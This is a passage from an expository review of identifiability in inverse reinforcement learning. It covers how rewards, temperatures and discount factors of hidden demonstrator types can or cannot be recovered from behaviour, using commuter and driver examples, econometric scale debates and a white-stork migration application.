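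Several rewards can be compatible with a type's policy. If the policy is soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational, this ambiguity is harmless for training a machine in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because Skalse and Abate prove that all the compatible rewards rank every possible policy in the same order. If the demonstrator is strictly optimal, the compatible rewards may rank the inferior policies differently, except in trivial environments, and they are sure to agree on the best policies only if the demonstrator takes each optimal action some of the time.

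These results concern one demonstrator, but they have some consequences for a mixture. For a given starting state s₀, shaping changes a type's total reward by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), under every policy. A planner who maximises a weighted sum of all the types' rewards therefore chooses the same policy with or without shaping. But if the planner wants to help the worst-off type, shaping can change which type that is. A planner who wants to know what the types disagree about faces the ambiguity shown in the table.

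The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the discount factor falls from γ₁ to γ₂, the previously harmless addition γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) equals γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is harmless under γ₂, plus a remainder (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). The remainder acts as a real reward for reaching s', and it can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. Skalse and Abate therefore find that even a tiny change in the discount factor can make two compatible rewards disagree as much as their measure allows, as long as actions affect what happens next.

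They prove the same for any change in the transition probabilities, but this result relies on allowing rewards to depend on the next state as well. Suppose an action leads to two states with equal probability, and the reward is 1,000 in one and −1,000 in the other. The average is zero, so these rewards don't affect behaviour, but if the probabilities change to 51% and 49%, the average becomes 20. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, as in the inversion formula, transfer to new dynamics is sometimes possible.

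These are worst-case results with a yes-or-no answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much loss the ambiguity can cause in a particular use, such as imitating a demonstrator, planning under new dynamics, or judging which of two policies someone would prefer. For each decision the analyst could take, they find the largest loss over all compatible rewards, and they recommend the decision that minimizes it. The usual practice of picking any compatible reward and treating it as the truth does not guarantee the smallest worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss is too large even for the recommended decision, the analyst needs more data or stronger assumptions.

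### Restricting what a reward can look like

One stronger assumption is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption is testable, because some policies do not fit any such reward. For the commuters, the train would have no immediate advantage in either state, so the log-odds would have to be 0.9D after either kind of day. The alternators' log-odds are 1.39 and −0.85, so no such reward fits their policy.

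The restriction fits commuters who take the train on 80% of days regardless of what they did the day before. But it then implies a reward of 1.54 for having taken the train yesterday instead of 1.39 for taking it today, although the two are equivalent after discounting.

When a state-only reward fits, it is unique up to a constant if the actions differ enough in where they lead. Cao and colleagues describe one way this can fail, which a chessboard illustrates. Suppose every move takes the agent from a white square to a black one or back. Adding c to the reward of every white square and subtracting c/γ from that of every black square doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent cannot change when it visits each colour. Letting the agent stay put in even one square would remove this ambiguity.

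Another option is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a commuter's reward has two parts, one for taking the train and one for switching transport in either direction. The two weights and the two values of V make four unknowns, and each type's policy supplies four equations, one for each state and action. Solving them gives alternators a reward of 0.39 for taking the train and 1.12 for each switch, and habitual commuters −0.15 and −1.12. The types now differ mainly in their reward for switching. These weights depend on the assumption that switching to the train has the same reward as switching back, and they reproduce the policies exactly whether or not that is true.

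A third restriction is that the decision problem ends, the reward stays the same from day to day, and the observer knows the value of the final state. The observer can then infer V from how behaviour changes as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this determines the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d moves, d + 1 decisions are enough, so for a commuter who starts with the car, the observer needs only the last two days.

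All three restrictions apply to one type at a time, so the types can have completely different rewards. The observer also doesn't need to compare populations.

### A second environment

Cao and colleagues' main way of removing the ambiguity is to observe the same reward at work under two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities. Writing out the inversion formula for both environments and subtracting removes the reward:

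λ log π¹(a|s) − λ log π²(a|s) = [V²(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ p²(s'|s,a) V²(s')] − [V¹(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ p¹(s'|s,a) V¹(s')]

The superscripts number the environments. The left-hand side is known, and the right-hand side is linear in the unknown values. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so at best the equations determine everything except that constant.

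In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into a condition that is easy to check. Let Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. The condition uses a matrix with one block row for each action, formed by I − γ₁Tₐ¹ beside I − γ₂Tₐ², where I is the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

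The commuter's last day is an example of a second environment, because a person with no tomorrow behaves as if γ were zero. The matrix then has rank 3, as required for two states. If alternators who took the train yesterday take it again 15% of the time on their last day, D is 0.98 and the normalisation that gives the train no reward is right for them. If they take it 57% of the time, that supports the other normalisation. The log-odds must also change by the same amount after a car day as after a train day, or no single reward fits both environments.

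In simulations by Rolland and colleagues, the condition held for all 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-square gridworld, where the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. However, small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, so they give a margin that the estimates must clear. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the policies can also cause large errors in the reward.

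The condition always fails if some part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the demonstrator's actions and the rest of the state. A driver may love or hate sunshine but cannot bring it about, so this preference never affects the driver's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators with the same reward can reveal this part of it.

Behaviour can often be predicted even when the reward remains ambiguous. They give a second rank condition for when two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third. Roughly, it holds when demonstrations from the third would add no information about the reward. In a gridworld of 400 states where wind pushed the agent, demonstrators from four environments with different winds were enough to predict behaviour under other winds. In a model of a firm's investment where productivity changed by itself, the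 matrix for two environments had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but the observer could still predict behaviour in a third, much more volatile environment. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting quantities made it fully identifiable.

### Matching types across environments

The subtraction works because r(s,a) is the same in both environments and cancels. If the demonstrators in the second environment have a different reward, a term r¹(s,a) − r²(s,a) remains. This term has as many unknowns as there are equations, so it could account for any difference between the policies. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. therefore assume a single shared reward.

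Neither paper considers hidden types, so what follows is derived from their results. If each type keeps its reward when the environment changes, the observer can apply the rank condition to one type at a time. But type labels are arbitrary, so the observer has to pair the types found in one environment with those found in the other. Pairing types by how similar their policies are may give wrong matches, because the method relies on behaviour changing between the environments.

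The observer can sometimes detect a wrong pairing from the equations. Suppose the train earns nothing for either type, as in the second row of the table. On their last day, alternators take the train 62% of the time after a car day and 15% of the time after a train day. For habitual commuters, the figures are 44% and 88%. If the observer pairs the alternators' everyday policy with the habitual commuters' last-day policy, the log-odds of taking the train fall by 1.65 after a car day and rise by 2.82 after a train day, going from the everyday policy to the last-day one. No single reward could produce both changes, so the pairing must be wrong. With more actions, the observer has more checks of this kind.

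But this doesn't always work. In the city without habits, half the people take the train on 80% of days and half on 20%. Suppose a survey asks other residents enough questions about their last day to tell the types apart, and finds the same two groups. Pairing the groups correctly shows that half the people like the train and half like the car, but the opposite pairing also satisfies every equation. Under that pairing, the people who usually take the train would dislike riding it by 1.39, but gain 3.08 from having ridden it the day before. The groups are equally large, so their shares don't show which pairing is correct either.

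Type shares can show which type in one environment corresponds to which in the other if the shares are clearly different and the two samples come from the same population. In the city of alternators and habitual commuters, the shares are 40% and 60%. The simulation by Higgins and Jochmans suggests that, with 500 people and four observations each, the estimates would wrongly put alternators in the majority about one time in ten. Matching by share would therefore fail nearly one time in five with a separate sample of this size from each environment.

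Observing the same people in both environments is more reliable, as long as their types don't change. If the observer knows which commuter made each last-day choice, that commuter's choices on earlier days are evidence of their type. The observer can then solve linear equations for each type's last-day policy, and needs only one last-day choice per person.

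## Types that differ in reward or in rationality

So far the observer has known each type's temperature. If the observer doesn't know it, a less consistent type is ambiguous, because its members may want something different or may want the same thing and pursue it less reliably.

Suppose drivers pass two junctions, each with a faster and a slower road, and their choices have no later consequences. Steady drivers take the faster road with probability 0.881 at the first junction and 0.982 at the second. For wavering drivers the probabilities are 0.622 and 0.731. Two accounts fit these figures exactly:

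| Account | Steady drivers: advantage of faster road | Steady drivers: λ | Wavering drivers: advantage of faster road | Wavering drivers: λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, two temperatures | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Two rewards, one temperature | 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 1 |

In both rows, dividing reward by temperature gives log-odds of 2 and 4 for steady drivers and 0.5 and 1 for wavering drivers.

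The same is true when choices have later consequences. If Q and V solve the equations of the soft-optimal model for reward r and temperature λ, then cQ and cV solve them for reward cr and temperature cλ, for any c > 0. The policy depends only on (Q − V)/λ, so c cancels and the policy doesn't change. A Boltzmann-rational policy doesn't change either, because multiplying r by c also multiplies Q_opt by c. A population with one reward and two temperatures therefore produces the same distribution of trajectories as a population with two proportional rewards and one temperature. Longer records, more people and new environments don't help distinguish the two populations, because their policies agree in every environment.

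This ambiguity matters when comparing types, but not when serving one type at a time, since the same road is better in both accounts. Suppose taking the slower road is a mistake, and a city can give a navigation device to only one group at the first junction. In the first account, wavering drivers lose 0.38 per visit on average and steady drivers lose 0.12, so the wavering drivers need the device more. In the second account, wavering drivers lose 0.19 and steady drivers lose 0.24, so the steady drivers should get it.

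Behaviour alone can't show whether a demonstrator's random choices are mistakes. Economists usually assume that the randomness comes from influences the observer can't see. If so, a high temperature means only that those influences vary a lot, and a driver who wavers may be perfectly rational but have more errands to run.

### What behaviour can rule out

Although behaviour can't show that two types share a reward, it can show that they don't. This is easiest to see for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, whose Q_opt doesn't depend on the temperature. If two types differ only in temperature, then for every state s and every pair of actions a and b,

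log(π₁(a|s)/π₁(b|s)) = (λ₂/λ₁) · log(π₂(a|s)/π₂(b|s))

A single reward can fit both types only if the log-odds of one type are the same positive multiple of the other's everywhere. For the steady and wavering drivers, this multiple is 4 at both junctions. If wavering drivers took the faster road with probability 0.622 at the second junction too, the multiples would be 4 and 8, so no single reward would fit both types.

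With n states and k actions, each type has n(k − 1) independent log-odds. Finding the multiple uses one of them, which leaves n(k − 1) − 1 restrictions to test. A single choice between two options leaves none, so a difference in temperature could explain why the two types picked the better-paid job 60% and 90% of the time. If the first type had picked it only 40% of the time, the types would have to have different rewards, because no positive temperature can reverse a preference.

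For soft-optimal demonstrators, the log-odds don't have to be proportional, because a demonstrator who expects to choose more randomly later also places more value on having options. Suppose a left turn leads to two equally good roads, a right turn leads to one road just as good, and turning right earns 1 more immediately. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of turning left are 0.62 − 1/λ. A driver with λ = 0.5 turns left 20% of the time, and one with λ = 2 turns left 53% of the time. Because they favour opposite turns, an analyst who applied the Boltzmann-rational test would wrongly conclude that they have different rewards.

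The analyst must therefore compare rewards instead of log-odds. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, use a convenient normalisation called centring, which shapes a reward until its average over actions is zero in every state. There is exactly one way to do this. Let C(r) be the centred version of r. By the inversion formula, λ log π and r differ only by shaping, so they have the same centred version. Dividing by λ gives

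C(log π) = C(r)/λ

The left-hand side depends only on the policy. If two types have the same reward up to shaping, their values of C(log π) must be positive multiples of each other. Conversely, if the values are positive multiples, a single reward with two temperatures reproduces both policies. This condition again imposes n(k − 1) − 1 restrictions.

This test works equally well if one action's reward is set to zero in every state. With this normalisation, the train's rewards were both positive for alternators and both negative for habitual commuters. Multiplying one pair by a positive number can't produce the other, so the two types can't differ only in rationality.

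If rewards are unrestricted, the test can reject the hypothesis that the types differ only in rationality, but never the hypothesis that they differ only in reward. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward at any given temperature, so a set of such policies is always compatible with a single temperature.

### Crossing rewards with temperatures

Zhu and colleagues build a mixture in which types can differ in reward, rationality, or both. The model has K rewards and H temperatures, and each of the KH combinations is a type with its own share ωₖₕ. With two rewards and two temperatures, for example, each reward group contains one type that follows its reward more consistently than the other. As in the earlier mixtures, a demonstrator's combination is hidden and stays fixed throughout a trajectory. The method doesn't need a record of which trajectories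 came from the same person.

Zhu and colleagues normalise each reward function in two ways so that the policy determines both the reward function and the temperature. They centre it, which removes the freedom to shape the reward, and they fix its scale by requiring it to have length 1. The squared length is a weighted average of squared rewards over all states and actions, with weights that the analyst chooses.

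They prove that the distribution of trajectories identifies K, H, the rewards, the temperatures and the shares, up to label permutation, if:

- the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the features that make up the reward;
- every state is reachable from every other;
- the rewards are all different, the temperatures are all different, and every combination has a positive share.

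The proof begins with infinitely long trajectories. The fraction of time that a demonstrator spends on each state and action converges to values that reveal their policy, so different types converge to different values. Linear algebra then shows that if two such models, each with KH types, assign the same probabilities to all trajectories of 2KH|X| − 1 actions, where |X| is the number of states, they do so for trajectories of every length. With one state, the required length is 2M − 1 for M = KH types, the same number that Kasahara and Shimotsu's method requires when the state never changes. With many states, it is far more than the four observations that Higgins and Jochmans require, but Zhu and colleagues don't require the types' behaviour to be linearly independent.

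They also prove that a model with KH rewards and a single temperature can't reproduce a crossed model with two or more temperatures when trajectories are this long. This holds only because every reward must have length 1. Without that requirement, reward and temperature would again be ambiguous, since the analyst could replace reward rₖ at temperature λₕ with reward rₖ/λₕ at temperature 1 and obtain the same trajectories. The temperature identified by the theorem is therefore the amount of randomness relative to the strength of preference. The normalisation assumes that no group simply cares less about everything.

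It also affects comparisons between groups that want different things. Suppose one group cares only about the first junction and another cares only about the second, equally strongly. If the junctions have equal weights, both groups get the same temperature. If the first junction has four times the weight of the second, the first group's reward is twice as long as the second group's before normalisation, and its estimated temperature is half as high, although neither group's behaviour has changed. Whether the groups share a temperature therefore depends on the analyst's weights, but the ratio of two temperatures under the same reward does not.

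### How well the crossed model works

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated demonstrators moving around a grid of 80 squares. Each demonstrator had one of two rewards, which favoured opposite corners, and a temperature of either 0.5 or 1.5. All four combinations were equally common. The table gives average results over 50 data sets of 300 trajectories each, with standard deviations in brackets. The agreement score compares the estimated groups with the true ones for new trajectories. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random sorting.

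| Actions per trajectory | Agreement score | Lower temperature (true value 0.5) | Higher temperature (true value 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 (0.04) | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.45 (0.41) |
| 100 | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.50 (0.05) | 1.50 (0.12) |
| 1,000 | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.50 (0.01) | 1.50 (0.03) |

The theorem guarantees identification from 639 actions for this model, but estimates from 100 actions were already centred on the true values. Sorting individuals is harder than estimating the temperatures, because more trajectories improve the estimates but don't add actions to any individual's record. Closer temperatures are also harder to separate. With four temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, the agreement score was only 0.46 even with 1,000 actions per trajectory.

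In a separate comparison with 1,000 actions, a model with four rewards and one temperature scored 0.50, against 0.97 for the crossed model. A method that sorted everyone perfectly by reward but ignored temperature would also score 0.50. But the comparison required every reward to have length 1, and a single-temperature model with rewards of any length could have matched the crossed model exactly. The simulation therefore shows how much the score falls when the analyst ignores differences in scale, but it doesn't show that those differences are differences in rationality.

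Zhu and colleagues then applied the method to 140 autumn migration trajectories from 79 white storks, each trajectory covering one bird in one year. They divided the migration corridor into 7,893 squares and recorded each day whether a bird stayed in its square or moved in one of eight directions. Using BIC, they selected a model with four rewards and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). Birds assigned to a reward for flying southwest were mostly in their first year, while those assigned to a reward for staying in the north were 2.4 years old on average.

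The storks' records give strong evidence for more than one temperature, given the normalisation. A model with four rewards and a single temperature had a BIC 198 points worse than the selected model. The number of rewards is less certain, since a model with three rewards and three temperatures was only 1.75 points worse. The theorem assumes that every combination has members, but three of the twelve were practically empty. For this model, the theorem's sufficient record length would be 189,431 daily moves, or more than 500 years, whereas the average record had 74 moves. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these records identify the model, though shorter records may still be enough.

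The storks also show why a temperature may not measure irrationality. Birds with higher estimated temperatures tended to fly farther ahead of others in their reward group. Zhu and colleagues connect this with earlier studies in which leading storks flew irregularly while searching for rising air, and followers used their movements as cues. If this explains the higher temperatures, the leaders' irregular paths serve a purpose that the model's reward leaves out, so the model treats those paths as noise.

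### Estimating the skill of known demonstrators

An observer who knows who produced each trajectory can try to estimate each person's skill together with a reward that everyone shares. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) does this with two kinds of error. Demonstrator i acts on a reward with feature weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward and εᵢ is a personal bias, and chooses with temperature λᵢ (the paper uses its inverse, called precision). For example, a racing driver may misjudge what makes a good lap (εᵢ), or know it but drive inconsistently (λᵢ).

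They show that the true θ maximises the likelihood of the data, but that other values do too. If the biases are unrestricted, every value of θ fits equally well, because behaviour depends only on (θ + εᵢ)/λᵢ and an opposite change in every εᵢ can cancel any change in θ. For example, if three drivers act at λ = 1 on weights of 1, 2 and 3 for speed, the true weight could be 2 with biases of −1, 0 and 1, or 10 with biases of −9, −8 and −7. It could even be zero, in which case the drivers would have no shared weight on speed. Fitting the data better therefore can't bring the estimate closer to the truth.

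The practical version of the method adds a penalty on large biases, which favours a weight of 2 in this example. This amounts to assuming that people's errors are small and roughly cancel out. If everyone overestimates the importance of speed, the estimate will include that error as part of the true reward. If the demonstrators belong to two groups that want opposite things, the estimate will lie between them and treat both as biased. Because the method has to assume that there is one true reward, it can't be used to test that assumption.

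In Beliaev and Pedarsani's gridworld simulations, the assumption held by construction, because the biases were random draws with mean zero. The method's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from standard IRL, which treats all demonstrators as equally good. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task with inaccurate and inconsistent demonstrators, the learned policy earned 1.28 times as much reward as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for a similar method without the skill parameters. On the Atari game Space Invaders, adding recordings of human players to an expert's data raised the method's score from 768 to 910, while the comparison method hardly improved (754 to 755). These results are good evidence that the method can train machines from uneven demonstrations, but they provide little evidence about whether it recovers what people want, because Beliaev and Pedarsani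 examined the recovered rewards only in the gridworld.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study an observer who watches an optimal demonstrator and several less skilled ones with the same goal, such as professional and amateur racing drivers. They find that the additional demonstrators can greatly reduce the set of rewards compatible with the data, but the observer must already know which demonstrator is optimal and that the others share its goal.

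### The dispute over scale

Economists who study choices between products or means of transport have long argued over the same ambiguity. They call 1/λ the scale and refer to the weights on a product's features as tastes. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, warned against comparing weights estimated from different groups as though the scales were equal. They proposed first checking whether the weights are proportional. The analyst fits one model in which the groups share tastes but may differ in scale, and another in which each group has its own weights. If the second model doesn't fit significantly better, the groups may have the same tastes. With J weights, the comparison tests J − 1 restrictions, as in the test for types that differ only in temperature.

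Ratios of weights can be compared between groups even if their scales differ, because the scale cancels. If one group of travellers has a weight of −0.10 per minute and −0.40 per euro, and another has −0.05 and −0.20, both will pay €15 to save an hour. The estimates don't show whether the second group chooses more randomly or cares half as much about both time and money.

The dispute concerns populations in which every person may have different weights. The standard model, mixed logit, gives the weights a distribution across people, often a normal one. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) added a personal scale, which multiplies all of a person's weights by the same factor. Their model therefore has separate parameters for differences in scale and in taste. Models with a personal scale beat mixed logit by BIC on all ten data sets. Fiebig and colleagues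 took this as evidence that much of what looks like variation in taste is variation in scale, with some people choosing almost at random and others following nearly rigid rules.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, agreed that people probably differ in scale but denied that random coefficients models can isolate it. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of a person's scale and tastes. For any distribution of scales and tastes, a model with no personal scale can use the resulting distribution of the product and fit identically. They argue that when a model with a personal scale fits better than a particular mixed logit, it does so because it allows a more flexible distribution of weights.

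The two accounts of the steady and wavering drivers illustrate this argument, since the first uses differences in scale and the second fits equally well without them.

Hess and Rose are right that choices cannot separate scale from taste, because this follows from the algebra and not from any data set. The results of Fiebig and colleagues are still informative about how people's weights are distributed. When the weights tend to rise and fall together, a personal scale describes the pattern with few parameters and may predict choices well. But the same pattern would arise if some people cared more about every feature of the product.

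### Systematic errors

A temperature can only make choices more or less random. People also make systematic errors, such as planning too few steps ahead or forgetting relevant facts. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming a particular kind of error. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

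Every reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. There are other trivial explanations. The person may get a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for everything else, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward. Or they may get −1 for whatever they do and always take the worst action. More generally, if a planner p and a reward R explain the policy, so do the reward −R and a planner that responds to −R as p responds to R. For example, someone who plays chess well may want to win, or may want to lose and be extremely bad at losing.

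This reversal extends the ambiguity between reward and temperature. Setting c = −1 turns (r, λ) into (−r, −λ), which leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. A negative temperature describes someone who favours bad actions. IRL methods exclude this explanation by assuming that λ is positive; without that assumption, a temperature could reverse a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The trivial pairs add almost nothing to the policy, so they are among the simplest. A pair that matches our ordinary judgements about a person's goals and biases has to contain more information. Its reversed version is about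 as simple, so we can't use simplicity to choose between the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in this argument. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives the right pair the shortest description. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, a term without an agreed definition. But someone would already have to know the right pair to design a language around it.

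Without assumptions about the planner, a machine acting on someone's behalf can also incur a large loss. Whatever policy it follows, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible under any policy and reward. Observing the person in more environments helps if the planner is known to be soft-optimal, but not necessarily if the planner is unknown, because it may make different errors in each environment.

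For a mixture, the result implies that even an observer who has separated the types perfectly cannot tell whether they want different things. One reward and M planners can explain all M policies, as can M rewards and a single soft-optimal planner. In either explanation, the observer can reverse both the reward and the planner of any type independently of the others, which gives 2ᴹ possible combinations of rewards. The alternators, for example, might enjoy variety, or they might prefer a routine and keep failing to stick to it.

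### Assumptions and data that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that it can't get from observation. One example is the assumption that the planner is soft-optimal with a positive temperature. Their result doesn't show that all such assumptions are equally plausible. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share some normative assumptions.

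An observer can learn about the planner by watching the same people in tasks where the reward is known. Suppose the steady and wavering drivers also choose between two envelopes, one of which visibly contains €1 more. If steady drivers take the better envelope 88.1% of the time and wavering drivers 62.2%, their log-odds differ by the same factor of 4 as on the road, which is evidence that steady drivers are more consistent in general. If both groups take the better envelope 88.1% of the time, the wavering drivers probably care less about the faster road, relative to money, than the steady drivers.

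The envelopes also provide evidence against reversed planners, since it would be strange for someone to pursue money competently but do the opposite of what they want on the road. But the analyst has to assume that people are as consistent on the road as they are with envelopes. A single task measures λ only in units of money. The wavering drivers would make the same envelope choices whether they cared a quarter as much about everything, including money, or chose more randomly. To compare the groups' rewards, the analyst must still assume that €1 is worth the same to both.

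Learning planners from data is also difficult in practice. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into significant practical problems when they tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate one reduced them. An imperfect model of people's errors can therefore still be useful.

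The analyst can also ask people what they want. If most alternators say they wish they could stick to one form of transport, this is evidence that they are failing to keep to a routine. Their answers are also behaviour, so interpreting them requires assumptions about honesty and self-knowledge. These may be easier to defend than assumptions about how people plan a commute. The analyst needs answers from only some members of each type, provided they are typical of it.

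## Types that differ in reward or in patience

Suppose people choose between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward R that arrives d steps later, with nothing else to decide in the meantime. At temperature λ = 1, the log-odds of waiting are γᵈR − 1. When the delay is two steps, one type waits with probability 0.650 and another with probability 0.430. The second type may be less patient, or it may care less about the later reward:

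| Account | First type | Second type | Second type waits, d = 2 | Second type waits, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, two discount factors | γ = 0.9, R = 2 | γ = 0.6, R = 2 | 0.430 | 0.550 |
| Two rewards, one discount factor | γ = 0.9, R = 2 | γ = 0.9, R = 0.889 | 0.430 | 0.450 |

The two accounts give the same predictions as long as the delay stays at two steps. If the later reward grew by half, 52% of the second type would wait under either account. But if the delay fell to one step, a majority of the second type would wait under the first account and only a minority under the second.

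An observer who sees choices at both delays can therefore tell which account is correct. Adding 1 to the log-odds of waiting gives γR at one step and γ²R at two, and dividing the second by the first gives γ. If the second type waits with probabilities 0.550 and 0.430, γ is 0.72/1.2 = 0.6. If the temperature is unknown, the observer also needs choices without any delay. In this example, the log-odds fall from 1 with no delay to 0.2 at one step and −0.28 at two. The second fall is 0.6 times the first at any temperature, because the temperature divides both falls.

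This calculation assumes that R does not depend on the delay, which is an exclusion restriction. Without this assumption, a type with γ = 0.9 fits the same choices if R is 1.333 after one step and 0.889 after two. A patient person who believed the promised reward had a one-in-three chance of falling through at each step would make the same choices, at every delay, as an impatient person who trusted the promise.

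### Any discount factor fits any policy

The inversion formula of Cao and colleagues holds for any discount factor, so the same ambiguity exists in every environment. Suppose a type has reward r, discount factor γ and value function V, and an analyst wrongly assumes the discount factor g. The type's policy is also soft-optimal for g and the reward

r_g(s,a) = r(s,a) + (γ − g) Σₛ′ p(s'|s,a) V(s')

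because r_g plus the future discounted by g equals r plus the future discounted by γ. Q, V and the policy all stay the same. If g is too high, the analyst gives the future too much weight and compensates by lowering the reward of actions that lead to valuable states.

Applying this formula to each type in turn shows that a population with one reward and M discount factors produces the same trajectories as some population with M rewards and one discount factor. The converse does not always hold, because a difference in patience cannot explain why one type prefers R to 1 when both are available immediately and another prefers 1.

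Choices alone do not determine the discount factor (Rust, 1994; Magnac and Thesmar, 2002). Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, report that applied researchers usually fix it at a plausible value such as 0.95, although estimates vary widely between populations and kinds of choice. When there are several types, assigning them all the same discount factor makes every difference in patience look like a difference in reward.

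### Changing only the future

Unlike temperature, patience can show up in how people respond to a changed environment, provided the change affects their future but not their current reward. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their costs until their annual spending reached $2,510, then 100% until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after the price rose, while one who looked ahead would cut back before reaching $2,510. The exclusion restriction is that a given purchase has the same immediate reward at two levels of spending below $2,510.

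To turn this idea into an equation, suppose that a reference action, called 0, has a reward of zero in every state, and that another action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂. Let ℓ(s) be the log-odds of a against 0. With λ = 1,

ℓ(s₁) − ℓ(s₂) = γ [F(s₁) − F(s₂)]

F(s) = Σₛ′ [p(s'|s,a) − p(s'|s,0)] V(s')

V(s) = −log π(0|s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s'|s,0) V(s')

F(s) is how much more the next state is worth, on average, after action a than after action 0. For any trial value of γ, the analyst can compute V and F from the choice and transition probabilities, then check whether the first equation holds. The reward of a has dropped out, so γ is the only unknown.

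But γ also affects V, so the equation can have several solutions. People may respond weakly to a change in their prospects because they care little about the future, even if the change is large, or because the change is small, even if they care a lot. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, people take an action 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 fit exactly. The immediate reward of the action is about 0.08 if γ = 0.34 and 0.28 if γ = 0.95. If each of M types has two such solutions, the population has 2ᴹ possible descriptions.

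Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition, only finitely many values of γ below any given limit short of 1 solve the equation. Some environments allow only one solution. In the bus-engine model, for example, the future after a replacement does not depend on how worn the old engine was, which removes the second appearance of γ from the equation. When the final period is known and rewards stay the same over the last two periods, comparing those periods also leaves at most one solution, as long as either behaviour or the value of the future differs between them.

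Magnac and Thesmar had already found a condition that always leaves one solution, but it requires two states to have the same "current value", which combines immediate rewards with part of the future rewards. Abbring and Daljord object that this quantity compares two unnatural plans, in which a person takes one action now, must take the reference action next, and can choose freely only after that. They add that applied papers often cite the result as though it covered restrictions on immediate rewards.

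A second exclusion restriction can rule out false solutions. In another example, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and a second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. Sampling error can obscure this agreement. In a simulated sample from the same model, the solutions were 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, which made a low discount factor look more likely. Abbring and Daljord therefore recommend estimating the whole set of plausible values. If no discount factor between 0 and 1 satisfies an exclusion restriction, the analyst should reject that restriction.

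Exclusion restrictions do not help if people's choices have no later consequences. In the city without habits, how someone travels today has no effect on tomorrow, so an announcement about future fares would not change anyone's behaviour today, however patient they were.

The estimate of γ also depends on the normalisation. Suppose that on their last day before moving away, some commuters take the train 20% of the time if they drove the day before and 70% of the time if they took the train. One day earlier, the corresponding figures are 29% and 79%. If the reward for driving is the same after either kind of day, starting the last day after a train day is worth 0.98 more than starting it after a car day. The log-odds of taking the train are 0.49 higher on the earlier day, so γ = 0.5. But if the reward for driving is 0.44 lower after a train day, perhaps because the car is still at the station,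 the same figures give γ = 0.9. An analyst who sets the reward for driving to zero for everyone may therefore mistake a difference in where people leave their cars for a difference in patience.

### Experts who share a reward

Another approach is to compare types. Cao and colleagues showed that two known discount factors can be enough to recover a shared reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* studies the case where the discount factors are also unknown. The observer knows which expert produced each demonstration, so there is no mixture to separate. The reward depends only on the state the expert reaches next.

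For experts who always take the best action, a standard method chooses the reward that maximizes the margin between the best and second-best actions, summed over states. Adding up the margins of several experts does not work, as a small example in the paper shows. From the starting state, the first action usually leads straight to a goal worth 10. The second usually leads to a stop worth 6 and then to the goal. The third leads to a stop worth 7 and then to the goal, but succeeds only 60% of the time. An expert whose action fails stays put and tries again. The first action is best when γ is below 0.43, the second when γ is between 0.43 and 0.88, and the third when γ is above 0.88.

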